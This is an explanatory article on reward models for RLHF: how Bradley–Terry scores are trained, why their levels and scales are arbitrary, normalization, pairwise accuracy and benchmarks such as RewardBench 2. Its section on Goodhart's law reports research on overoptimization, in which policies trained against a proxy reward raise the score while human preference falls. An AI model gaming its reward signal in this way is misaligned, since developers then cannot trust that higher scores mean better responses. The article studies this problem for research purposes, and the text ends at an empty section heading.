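# Reward model scores as a measure of language model quality, and how they are exploited

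## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on records of which responses people, or other AI systems, preferred, so that preferred responses get higher scores. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a central step in making chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. Because the scores are already available, developers also quote them as evidence of how good a language model has become.

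Reward models are needed for tasks that have no answer key. A program cannot check whether a summary of a Reddit post is good the way it can check a sum. ROUGE, an older formula, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that ROUGE agreed with human choices about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people can often say which of two responses they prefer even when they would struggle to write a good one themselves. A reward model turns many such choices into a formula that can score new text.

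### From choices to a number

Training a reward model starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice and not the reason for it, which may have been the name, the fuller answer or the polite caution.

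Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of this kind, each between two summaries of the same post. A prompted language model now often does the labeling, alone or alongside people, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) attributes the rise of AI judges largely to the cost of human preference data.

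A reward model begins as a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer (a "head") that has one output. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the head takes a list of 4,096 numbers representing the text, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. The standard recipe uses only the output at the last token of the response, so the score applies to the whole response and doesn't show how much each sentence contributed.

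What remains is a rule for setting the weights, and the rule has to allow for disagreement. Even the researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, handles this by predicting probabilities. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

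P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two scores enter only through their difference. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt. A few values show how it behaves:

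| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The strength with which training pushes the two scores apart equals one minus the predicted chance. It is 0.73 in the first row and only 0.05 in the last, so training is driven mainly by pairs that the network still ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. Lambert notes that developers usually make a single pass through the data because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

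### What the number means

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is σ(2.0 − 1.0), or about 0.73. If another reward model gives them 7.0 and 6.0, the predicted chance and the loss are the same, so no amount of preference data could distinguish the two models. A score of 7.0 is therefore uninformative on its own, because the other response might have scored 6.0 or 9.0.

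A reward model's scores can be used to compare responses to the same prompt. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) states that the response with the higher score is more likely to be the one preferred by the raters who supplied the preference data. A higher score doesn't guarantee that those raters would prefer the response, or show that other raters would. Whether scores can be compared across prompts is a separate problem.

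The training data don't determine a reward model's zero point, so developers either choose one or accept whatever training produces. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) scored 19,270 responses with a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The median was 14.56, and nine tenths of the scores fell between −4.61 and 36.00. A score of 7.0 is therefore below the median in that sample, but on Stiennon and colleagues' scale it would be seven points above the average for the human-written summaries.

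Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. It measures how reliably raters would pick a response, not how much better that response is. If two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly every rater who notices it will choose the clean one, so the gap should be large under the model even though the difference is trivial. Annotators sometimes record how strongly they prefer a response, but developers commonly discard this information and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team added the strength of the preference to the loss as a margin, but Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank.

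### Three uses of the score

In RLHF the score is a training signal. The language model under training is the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift towards any text that happens to score well, including text unlike anything the raters ever compared. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

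objective = average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

KL divergence measures the drift. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical models are 0 nats apart. A response that training has made twenty times as probable contributes ln 20, or about 3 nats. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift is penalized, and it can be small. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. The second reason matters because there is little basis for trusting the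 score on unfamiliar text.

Lambert writes that by 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and much of the reinforcement learning in mathematics uses automatic answer checks instead of a reward model. Reward models are still used where no such check exists. The last training stage for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

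Developers can also use the score without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. This also moves the distribution of outputs away from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the amount as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.8 for sixteen and only 5.9 for a thousand. A team at Meta combined selection with training by sampling several answers per prompt, keeping the top-scoring one and fine-tuning the model on it. As the number of samples rose towards 100, the median score stayed flat while the maximum kept rising. The team interpreted the gap between the two as the potential gain from this method, but the gap measures a gain in score, and whether quality also improves depends on the reward model.

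The remaining use of a reward model is to measure a finished model's quality by averaging the scores of its responses to a set of prompts. Haldar and colleagues did this for five response generators while building a dataset, and took the averages to confirm that the generators differed in quality as intended. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest average, 18.67, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest, 4.02. The smaller model's last place is hard to dispute, since it gave the lowest-scoring of the five responses on 80% of prompts. The average is a poorer summary of the higher-ranked models. A Llama model averaged 17.32, just below a mid-sized Qwen model's 17.58, yet it gave the top-scoring response more often (28% of prompts against 22%) and also the lowest-scoring one more often (9% against 3%).

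People still report the average because it is quicker to get than human ratings and easy to present. The training set for the summarization work alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2 used about 4,000 prompts with three raters each. The raters' agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect. A reward model needs only one pass through a network per response, and it combines accuracy, tone, completeness and everything else that raters care about into one number that is easy to chart.

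*Llama 2* first used reward model scores to choose among candidate models at each round, "to save costs and increase iteration speed", and kept human evaluation for major versions. To check whether the scores were meaningful on their own, the team had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale. The scores lined up well with the ratings, which is evidence that a network trained only on comparisons can learn a usable absolute scale. But when the team used its own reward model to compare Llama 2 with ChatGPT, it warned that the reward model might favor Llama 2. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's lead shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons.

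Instead of using a scalar score, some developers prompt a language model to compare responses and explain its verdict, and others break quality into a rubric of yes-or-no checks. *RubricBench* (2026) presents both as ways to address the opacity of a single number, but warns that judges without a rubric often make up reasons for a biased verdict. Lambert finds that prompted judges have tended to do worse than ordinary scalar reward models on tests built for reward models.

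### When the measure is also the target

Researchers use the term proxy reward for the score that a developer optimizes, because it stands in for the quality the developer wants. Measuring how far the two diverge requires measuring quality at many points during optimization, and collecting human labels at every point would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead ran a simulation in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judgment. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize against one of these proxies and track the large model's score, called the gold reward. A gold reward is the output of a stronger reward model that stands in for true quality in an experiment. It can be measured exactly and inexpensively, but the gold model has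 errors of its own, so the experiment cannot show how far either model departs from human judgment.

The worry behind such experiments is Goodhart's law, an adage named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both make the score a target, while reporting an average treats it as a measure. A laboratory does both when it trains a policy against a reward model and then reports the policy's improved score on the same reward model. Because the training aimed to raise that score, the improvement doesn't show that the responses got better.

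Early evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Meta's team cited the law and, as a safeguard, tracked a second reward model trained on more varied public data. The team saw no divergence between the two and guessed that regular updates had helped. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimized policies much further against a fixed reward model and found that human preference for the summaries eventually fell. The same reward model's score can therefore be informative in one setting and misleading in another, so anyone reading a reported score has to ask when a higher score means a better response.

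## Can scores be compared across prompts and across reward models?

A reward model can score any response to any prompt, so developers can rank responses to different prompts in a single list. They do this when they filter training data by scoring a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeping, say, the top 30%. They also compare scores across prompts when they apply one cutoff for an acceptable answer to every prompt. Whether these comparisons are meaningful depends on the level and scale of the scores on each prompt, and ordinary preference training constrains the scale much more than the level.

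### The level on each prompt

Take a reward model r and any function c that depends only on the prompt x, and define a new reward model

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every same-prompt pair. They also rank the responses to each prompt identically, so they have the same pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher) and the same best-of-n choices. Zhao (2026) proves this result in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, and concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately.

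Suppose two essays score 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to a coding question score 1.5 and 0.5. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses keeps one essay and one coding answer. If the reward model added 3 to both coding scores, it would fit the training data equally well, but the developer would keep both coding answers and neither essay.

The Bradley–Terry model was originally applied to a fixed set of players who compete with one another. In that setting, the only change to the scores that leaves the model's predictions the same is adding one constant to all of them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes that constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero. Chatbot leaderboards also compare a fixed set of players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one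 with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward model data, however, responses to different prompts are never compared, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt. A dataset with 10,000 prompts is like 10,000 leagues with no matches between them, and it leaves 10,000 constants undetermined.

Reinforcement learning doesn't determine the levels either. Adding c(x) to every score on prompt x changes every policy's expected score on that prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves this for the usual objective with a KL penalty. Under that objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where r is the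 score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies each of these products by e^(c(x)/β), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

### The scale

Multiplying every score by a constant changes the loss. If all scores double, a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the predicted chance that raters choose the higher-scoring response rises from 0.73 to 0.88. At most one of these probabilities can match how often raters choose that response.

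Disagreement among raters therefore sets the unit of the score. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from three assumptions: each response has a true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. In a variant with a skill parameter β, annotators pick the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in true value, so the labels depend only on the product of skill and gap. If one group of raters prefers a response 73% of the time and a more careful group, comparing the same two responses, prefers it 95% of the time, the fitted gap is 1 for the first group and almost 3 for the second.

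This works only if the disagreement shows up in the data. The loss, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows. If one response always wins, no finite gap minimizes the loss, and training pushes the scores apart for as long as it runs. Reward model data can look like this even when raters disagree, because each pair usually gets only one label. A network that memorizes the pairs can then fit every label as if it were certain. Conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the scale, as do stopping training early and penalizing large scores or weights. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits separate Bradley–Terry scores to a coding agent's attempts at each task, uses such a penalty. It also re-centers the scores after every step, because only their relative values matter. The scale of a finished reward model thus reflects the length of training and the strength of regularization,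 as well as how much the raters disagree.

Developers can check the scale by measuring calibration. Among pairs where a calibrated reward model gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, raters choose that response 80% of the time. The usual statistic, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Thies, Bengs and colleagues computed it in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly involves picking the best of four responses. They converted each response's score r into a probability by dividing e^r by the sum of e^r over all four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following exact instructions,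 perhaps because one small error there can make a whole answer fail.

If a reward model is overconfident throughout, dividing all its scores by a constant fitted on held-out comparisons can fix much of the problem without changing any ranking. But even a perfectly calibrated reward model can have arbitrary levels, because adding c(x) to all four scores multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by e^(c(x)), which leaves the fraction unchanged.

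Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to choose among responses only has to rank them correctly, so the level and scale of its scores don't matter. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from a single response, whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifiers' outputs as scores. In best-of-500 selection, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. A classifier's score is the log odds of winning against another response chosen at random, which is not what a Bradley–Terry score measures. Two reward models can therefore both be good at selection even though their scores measure different things.

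### What normalization can repair

Researchers usually adjust reward model scores before publishing them. The simplest adjustment is to subtract one constant from every score, as Stiennon and colleagues did to set the average for human-written summaries to 0. A summary that scores 2 on their scale may still score below the reference summary of the same post, because this adjustment doesn't remove the arbitrary differences in level between posts.

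Another convention is the z-score. The developer scores a fixed set of responses, then subtracts the mean score μ from each score and divides by the standard deviation s. This puts two reward models in a similar range, which helps when they share a chart. But a shifted score becomes (r + c(x) − μ)/s, which still contains the prompt's offset c(x). A gap of 1 now means one standard deviation of the fixed set, so applying σ to it no longer gives the chance that raters prefer one response to the other. Because s includes differences in level between prompts, dividing by it shrinks the gaps between responses to the same prompt more when a reward model's levels vary widely.

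Removing the prompt-dependent offset c(x) requires a separate adjustment for each prompt. The developer scores one or more reference responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average from the score of the response being evaluated. With a single reference, applying the logistic function σ to the difference gives the predicted probability that raters prefer the response to that reference.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues needed this adjustment in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) because they applied a curve to the scores before training on them, and the arbitrary offset changes the curve's effect. Their transformed score is log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is a reference score. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile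 of the scores. The curve matters most for responses that are already good. Suppose raters would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With transformed scores, the factor is about 1.01.

The same method helps when a developer combines two reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, while response B does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The sums of the raw scores are equal, because B's large lead on one property makes up for its weakness on the other. The sums of the transformed scores favor A by a factor of 1.8. The method assumes that judgments of the two properties are independent for a given prompt and response.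 Raw sums also give a reward model with an inflated scale more weight than the developer intended.

Subtracting a reference score sets zero at the quality of the reference responses on each prompt. If the model that wrote them answers one prompt well and another badly, its typical answer still scores about 0 on both. The subtraction removes the arbitrary offset between prompts, but also any real difference in how good the responses are.

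### Do the levels carry information anyway?

The proof shows that preference data do not fix the levels. A trained network still has some level on each prompt, which may be related to quality, and only an experiment can show whether it is.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran such an experiment in *Poolwise*. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, each rated by one annotator. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings, scored the whole pool of 1,512 responses. For each model, the researchers kept the top-scoring 30% of the pool, or 454 responses, and looked up how the annotators had rated them.

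Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The reward models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. To remove each prompt's score level, the researchers generated twelve reference responses per prompt with two small language models and subtracted their average score from the scores of the four candidates. This did not change the order of the candidates within any prompt. The selections got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, whereas they should have improved if the levels had been noise.

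The pairwise-trained models, whose training objective does not constrain the levels, lost 0.15 to 0.33 points after the subtraction, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for the rating-trained models. Skywork-Reward-V2 lost the most. Its selection was about 0.45 points better than random before the subtraction and only about 0.11 points better afterwards, so most of its advantage had come from the unconstrained levels. The rating-trained models made slightly better raw selections (3.28 to 3.33, compared with 3.20 to 3.27), although two of them had HelpSteer in their training data.

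The subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of each selection. The added responses had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the ones removed. Selections shifted from prompts where all the candidates were fairly good to prompts where they were fairly bad, because a mediocre answer can look strong next to weak references.

Score levels are probably useful across prompts because the same weights score every prompt. If training lowers the scores of responses with factual errors on some prompts, then a prompt on which all the responses contain errors will tend to get low scores. In a check that fits this explanation, the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. The correlation across prompts between a model's average score and the average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the level therefore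 seems to depend on how well a response fits its prompt, and not just on how the text looks.

The result held up fairly well elsewhere. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as length limits, subtracting the reference average lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, it slightly lowered coverage of the key content for five of the six models and made almost no difference for the other. Two Claude models that rated the HelpSteer responses directly also selected worse responses after the subtraction.

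The result depends on how much average response quality differs between prompts. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in ratings was between prompts, so there was something for the levels to track. Where prompts hardly differ, good levels cannot help much. The researchers also did not show that better selection leads to better models. They trained a small language model on data chosen with raw scores and again on data chosen with adjusted scores. Neither version did clearly better than the other or than the original model, but the evaluation was too insensitive to establish that the two versions were equally good.

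### Training a reward model to have comparable levels

If score levels can be useful without training for them, it might help to train for them directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training small reward models on ratings from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. For the four responses to a prompt, the average squared error between scores and ratings splits exactly into two parts. The first measures errors in the differences between responses. The second is the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, and it sets the level. They trained some models with the correct mean ratings, some with the means shuffled among prompts, and some without the second part. They trained each version five times and kept everything else the same. The table gives results on 1,123 new prompts, where random selection would give an average rating of 2.85.

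| Model size and target for each prompt's mean score | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the top-scoring 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, correct mean | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, shuffled mean | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, no target | 74.2% | 3.202 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct mean | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, shuffled mean | 74.7% | 3.234 |
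| 1.7 billion parameters, no target | 76.1% | 3.226 |

At both sizes, the models with no target for the mean were the most accurate within prompts, but the responses they selected across prompts were worse than those selected by the models trained on the correct means. The difference was about 0.1 points, in the same direction in all five runs. A developer who chose a reward model by pairwise accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one for filtering data.

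A companion experiment included ordinary Bradley–Terry models, trained on pairs from the related HelpSteer2 dataset. They chose the best of four responses to a prompt about as well as models trained on ratings with the correct means, with a difference of 0.016 points, well within the margin of error. They were 0.18 points worse at selection across prompts. The correct means don't explain all of that gap, because models trained only on the differences between ratings also beat the Bradley–Terry models, by 0.12 points.

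Ratings are one way to put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Sun and colleagues propose another, asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. In such a comparison, the offsets c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined, as with team ratings in a sports league.

The researchers' own argument for training on cross-prompt pairs is that annotators should label them more accurately. Two random responses to the same prompt from the same language model are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average. Under a simple model with normally distributed quality, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when β²σ² = 1 and 84.3% when β²σ² = 10, where σ² is here the variance in quality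 among responses to a prompt. In the experiments, which used 40,000 comparisons per reward model, training on cross-prompt pairs led to better best-of-500 selection than training on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly vanished when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

These experiments don't show that people can compare responses to different prompts. The labels came from existing reward models with added noise, and any two reward model scores can be compared. A person asked whether a good limerick is better than a decent explanation of mortgage interest may have no consistent answer. If the labeling reward model was itself trained on same-prompt pairs, its score level for each prompt was unconstrained, and those levels carry over into the new labels. Best-of-500 selection compares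 responses to a single prompt, so it tests whether the order improved, not whether score levels became comparable across prompts.

### Which comparisons are justified

Ranking responses to one prompt and comparing two policies on identical prompts are safe whatever each prompt's offset is. In the policy comparison, the offset enters both averages equally and cancels in the difference. If the prompts differ, the gap between the averages also includes the difference between the two sets' average offsets, so a policy can score higher because of the prompts it was given. Predicting preference rates from scores is justified only if the reward model is well calibrated on similar responses.

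Comparing scores across prompts requires evidence about the particular reward model and kind of data, and that evidence may not hold for other data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found score cutoffs that kept 30% of responses on one half of their HelpSteer prompts. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Scores can also vary with things other than quality. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, nearly every reward model gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A developer who wants to filter a dataset by raw score should first check a sample of the kept responses against human ratings or another outside measure.

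| Comparison | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| Which of two responses to one prompt scores higher | The training objective |
| Average scores of two policies on the same prompts | The training objective, as far as offsets are concerned |
| How often raters would prefer one response to another | Evidence of calibration |
| Responses to different prompts, or one cutoff for all prompts | Evidence for that reward model on similar data |
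| Raw scores from two different reward models | Neither |

The last row holds even for a single response. If one reward model gives it 7 and another gives it 5, the difference may come from the offset on that prompt, the raters' consistency or the number of training steps. Converting the scores to z-scores puts them in a similar range but doesn't remove the prompt's offset. A developer can instead compare which response each model scores higher in the same pairs, and how often that matches the human preferences the scores are supposed to predict.

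## How often does the higher score go to the better response?

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. It depends only on the order of the two scores in each pair, so developers can use it to compare any two reward models on the same pairs. Random scores would give an accuracy of 50%. Ranking two nearly equal summaries in the wrong order lowers accuracy as much as scoring a dangerous answer above a safe one.

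### The ceiling

No reward model can match every label, because people disagree. If 70% of raters would choose response A over response B, a reward model that scores A higher will match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, which is the best possible rate for that pair. The highest expected accuracy on a whole test set is the average share of raters in the majority across its pairs.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). A smaller version, with 1.3 billion parameters, agreed with labelers on 62.4%.

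A reward model that matches the labelers' agreement rate may still be below the highest possible accuracy on their labels. If 79% of labelers take the majority view on every pair, two random labelers agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), but a reward model that always sided with the majority would be 79% accurate. If labelers are instead unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 67% of the time, but the highest possible accuracy is 67%. An agreement rate of 67% is therefore compatible with any maximum between 67% and 79%, and narrowing that range requires several labels per pair.

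Accuracy also depends heavily on the pairs, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of the test. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the same 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

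Even careful judges sometimes disagree, because people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses, in which one response meets an individual user's wishes and the other avoids them. Human annotators gave both kinds good marks for correctness, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the user's wishes, they gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash prompted to act as a judge, picked the response that met the user's wishes 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model did so 67% to 72% of the time.

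None of these models had information about the user. They could still beat chance because many people want the same things, and because annotators also found the rejected responses slightly less helpful. But when two users want opposite things, a score that depends only on the prompt and the response must be wrong for one of them.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

Suppose three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Any set of scores puts at least one of these pairs in the wrong order. The best possible scores match 56% of the individual votes, while always siding with the majority would match 67%.

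The Bradley–Terry model also fails under milder conditions, because it requires log odds to add across comparisons. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time (log odds of 1) and B to C 73% of the time, the model holds only if they prefer A to C 88% of the time (log odds of 2). *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a set of scores can reproduce the choice rates exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses.

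Limited attention can break this condition even when every rater has the same values. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice equal the true difference in value multiplied by an attention factor, plus a term for default habits. The attention factor is small when the difference is hard to notice. For example, three responses, A, B and C, might have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over each of the others 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because B's advantage is obvious. The majority is right on every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. That ranking matches 63% of the votes, while the correct one would match 69%.

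Collecting more votes would not fix this, because a 60–40 split could come from either a small difference or a large one that few raters notice. Response times might help distinguish the two. In a visual task where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, decisions took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is unknown whether the same holds for people comparing long answers.

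Cycles appear in real votes, but they seem to be a minor problem. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models, and gave each of 32 models a single score. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from many people and prompts can also create cycles even when every voter is paying attention. In these data, ordinary disagreement limits accuracy far more than cycles do.

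### RewardBench 2

Researchers can raise the maximum achievable accuracy by testing reward models on responses that are right or wrong by some outside standard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response highest. Random scoring would earn credit 25% of the time. Accuracies on this benchmark tend to be lower than pairwise accuracies because a reward model gets no credit for ranking the correct response above only two of the three others.

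The remaining domain, Ties, contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

The table shows 2025 results for the reward model with the highest average and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

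| Domain | Prompts | What a correct response does | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids errors, according to two language models | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint that a program can check | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as a rubric requires | 96.7 | 88.1 |
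| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The average hides large differences between categories. Skywork's model almost never chose an off-topic answer, but it failed on a third of the prompts with a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. Gemini was better than Skywork's model at mathematics and worse in most other categories. The average also gives Ties, with 102 prompts, as much weight as Focus, with 495. Only 160 prompts test precise instructions, so sampling error alone is about 7 points either way, and the gap between the two models in that category may be due to chance.

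Because RewardBench 2 relies on clear standards of correctness, it barely tests which of two correct answers people would rather read. A reward model's scores reflect that preference as well as correctness.

### Specialized metrics

If a general reward model's accuracy varies by domain, a network built for one domain might do better there. Researchers in translation and summarization have built such networks for years and call them evaluation metrics. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares these metrics with large language models prompted to act as judges.

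In the translation test, a model predicts which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. Gehrmann used the test's harder pairs to compare CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, with the two best models previously tested on them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59 | 71 | 62 |
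| English to German | 68 | 61 | 69 |
| Chinese to English | 59 | 77 | 76 |
| English to Chinese | 86 | 80 | 79 |

CometKiwi had the best result for translations into Chinese and came within a point of the best for German, despite its small size. For translations into English it was clearly worse than GPT-4o.

Gehrmann's other test checks whether an article supports its summary. On 7,793 examples, a metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments. None of the prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. Those two agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the raters'. The dedicated metric had the advantage of training on the same dataset, and it may have learned those annotators' habits along with the task. The comparison supports specialized training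 but is weaker evidence about scalar reward models, because it included none.

Gehrmann argues that research on evaluation metrics and research on reward models should be more closely connected. Metrics and reward models both rate the quality of a text, and superficial features can skew the ratings of both. Yet less than 10% of the papers each field cites come from the other, and the earlier translation test did not include a translation metric as a baseline.

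There are also reasons to keep metrics and reward models separate. A metric should measure one well-defined quality in a way that other organizations can reproduce, whereas a reward model has to cover many tasks and its developer's own rules, such as when to refuse a request. Goodhart's law is another reason to keep some metrics out of training, so that they can still serve as independent checks.

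### Does higher accuracy lead to better responses?

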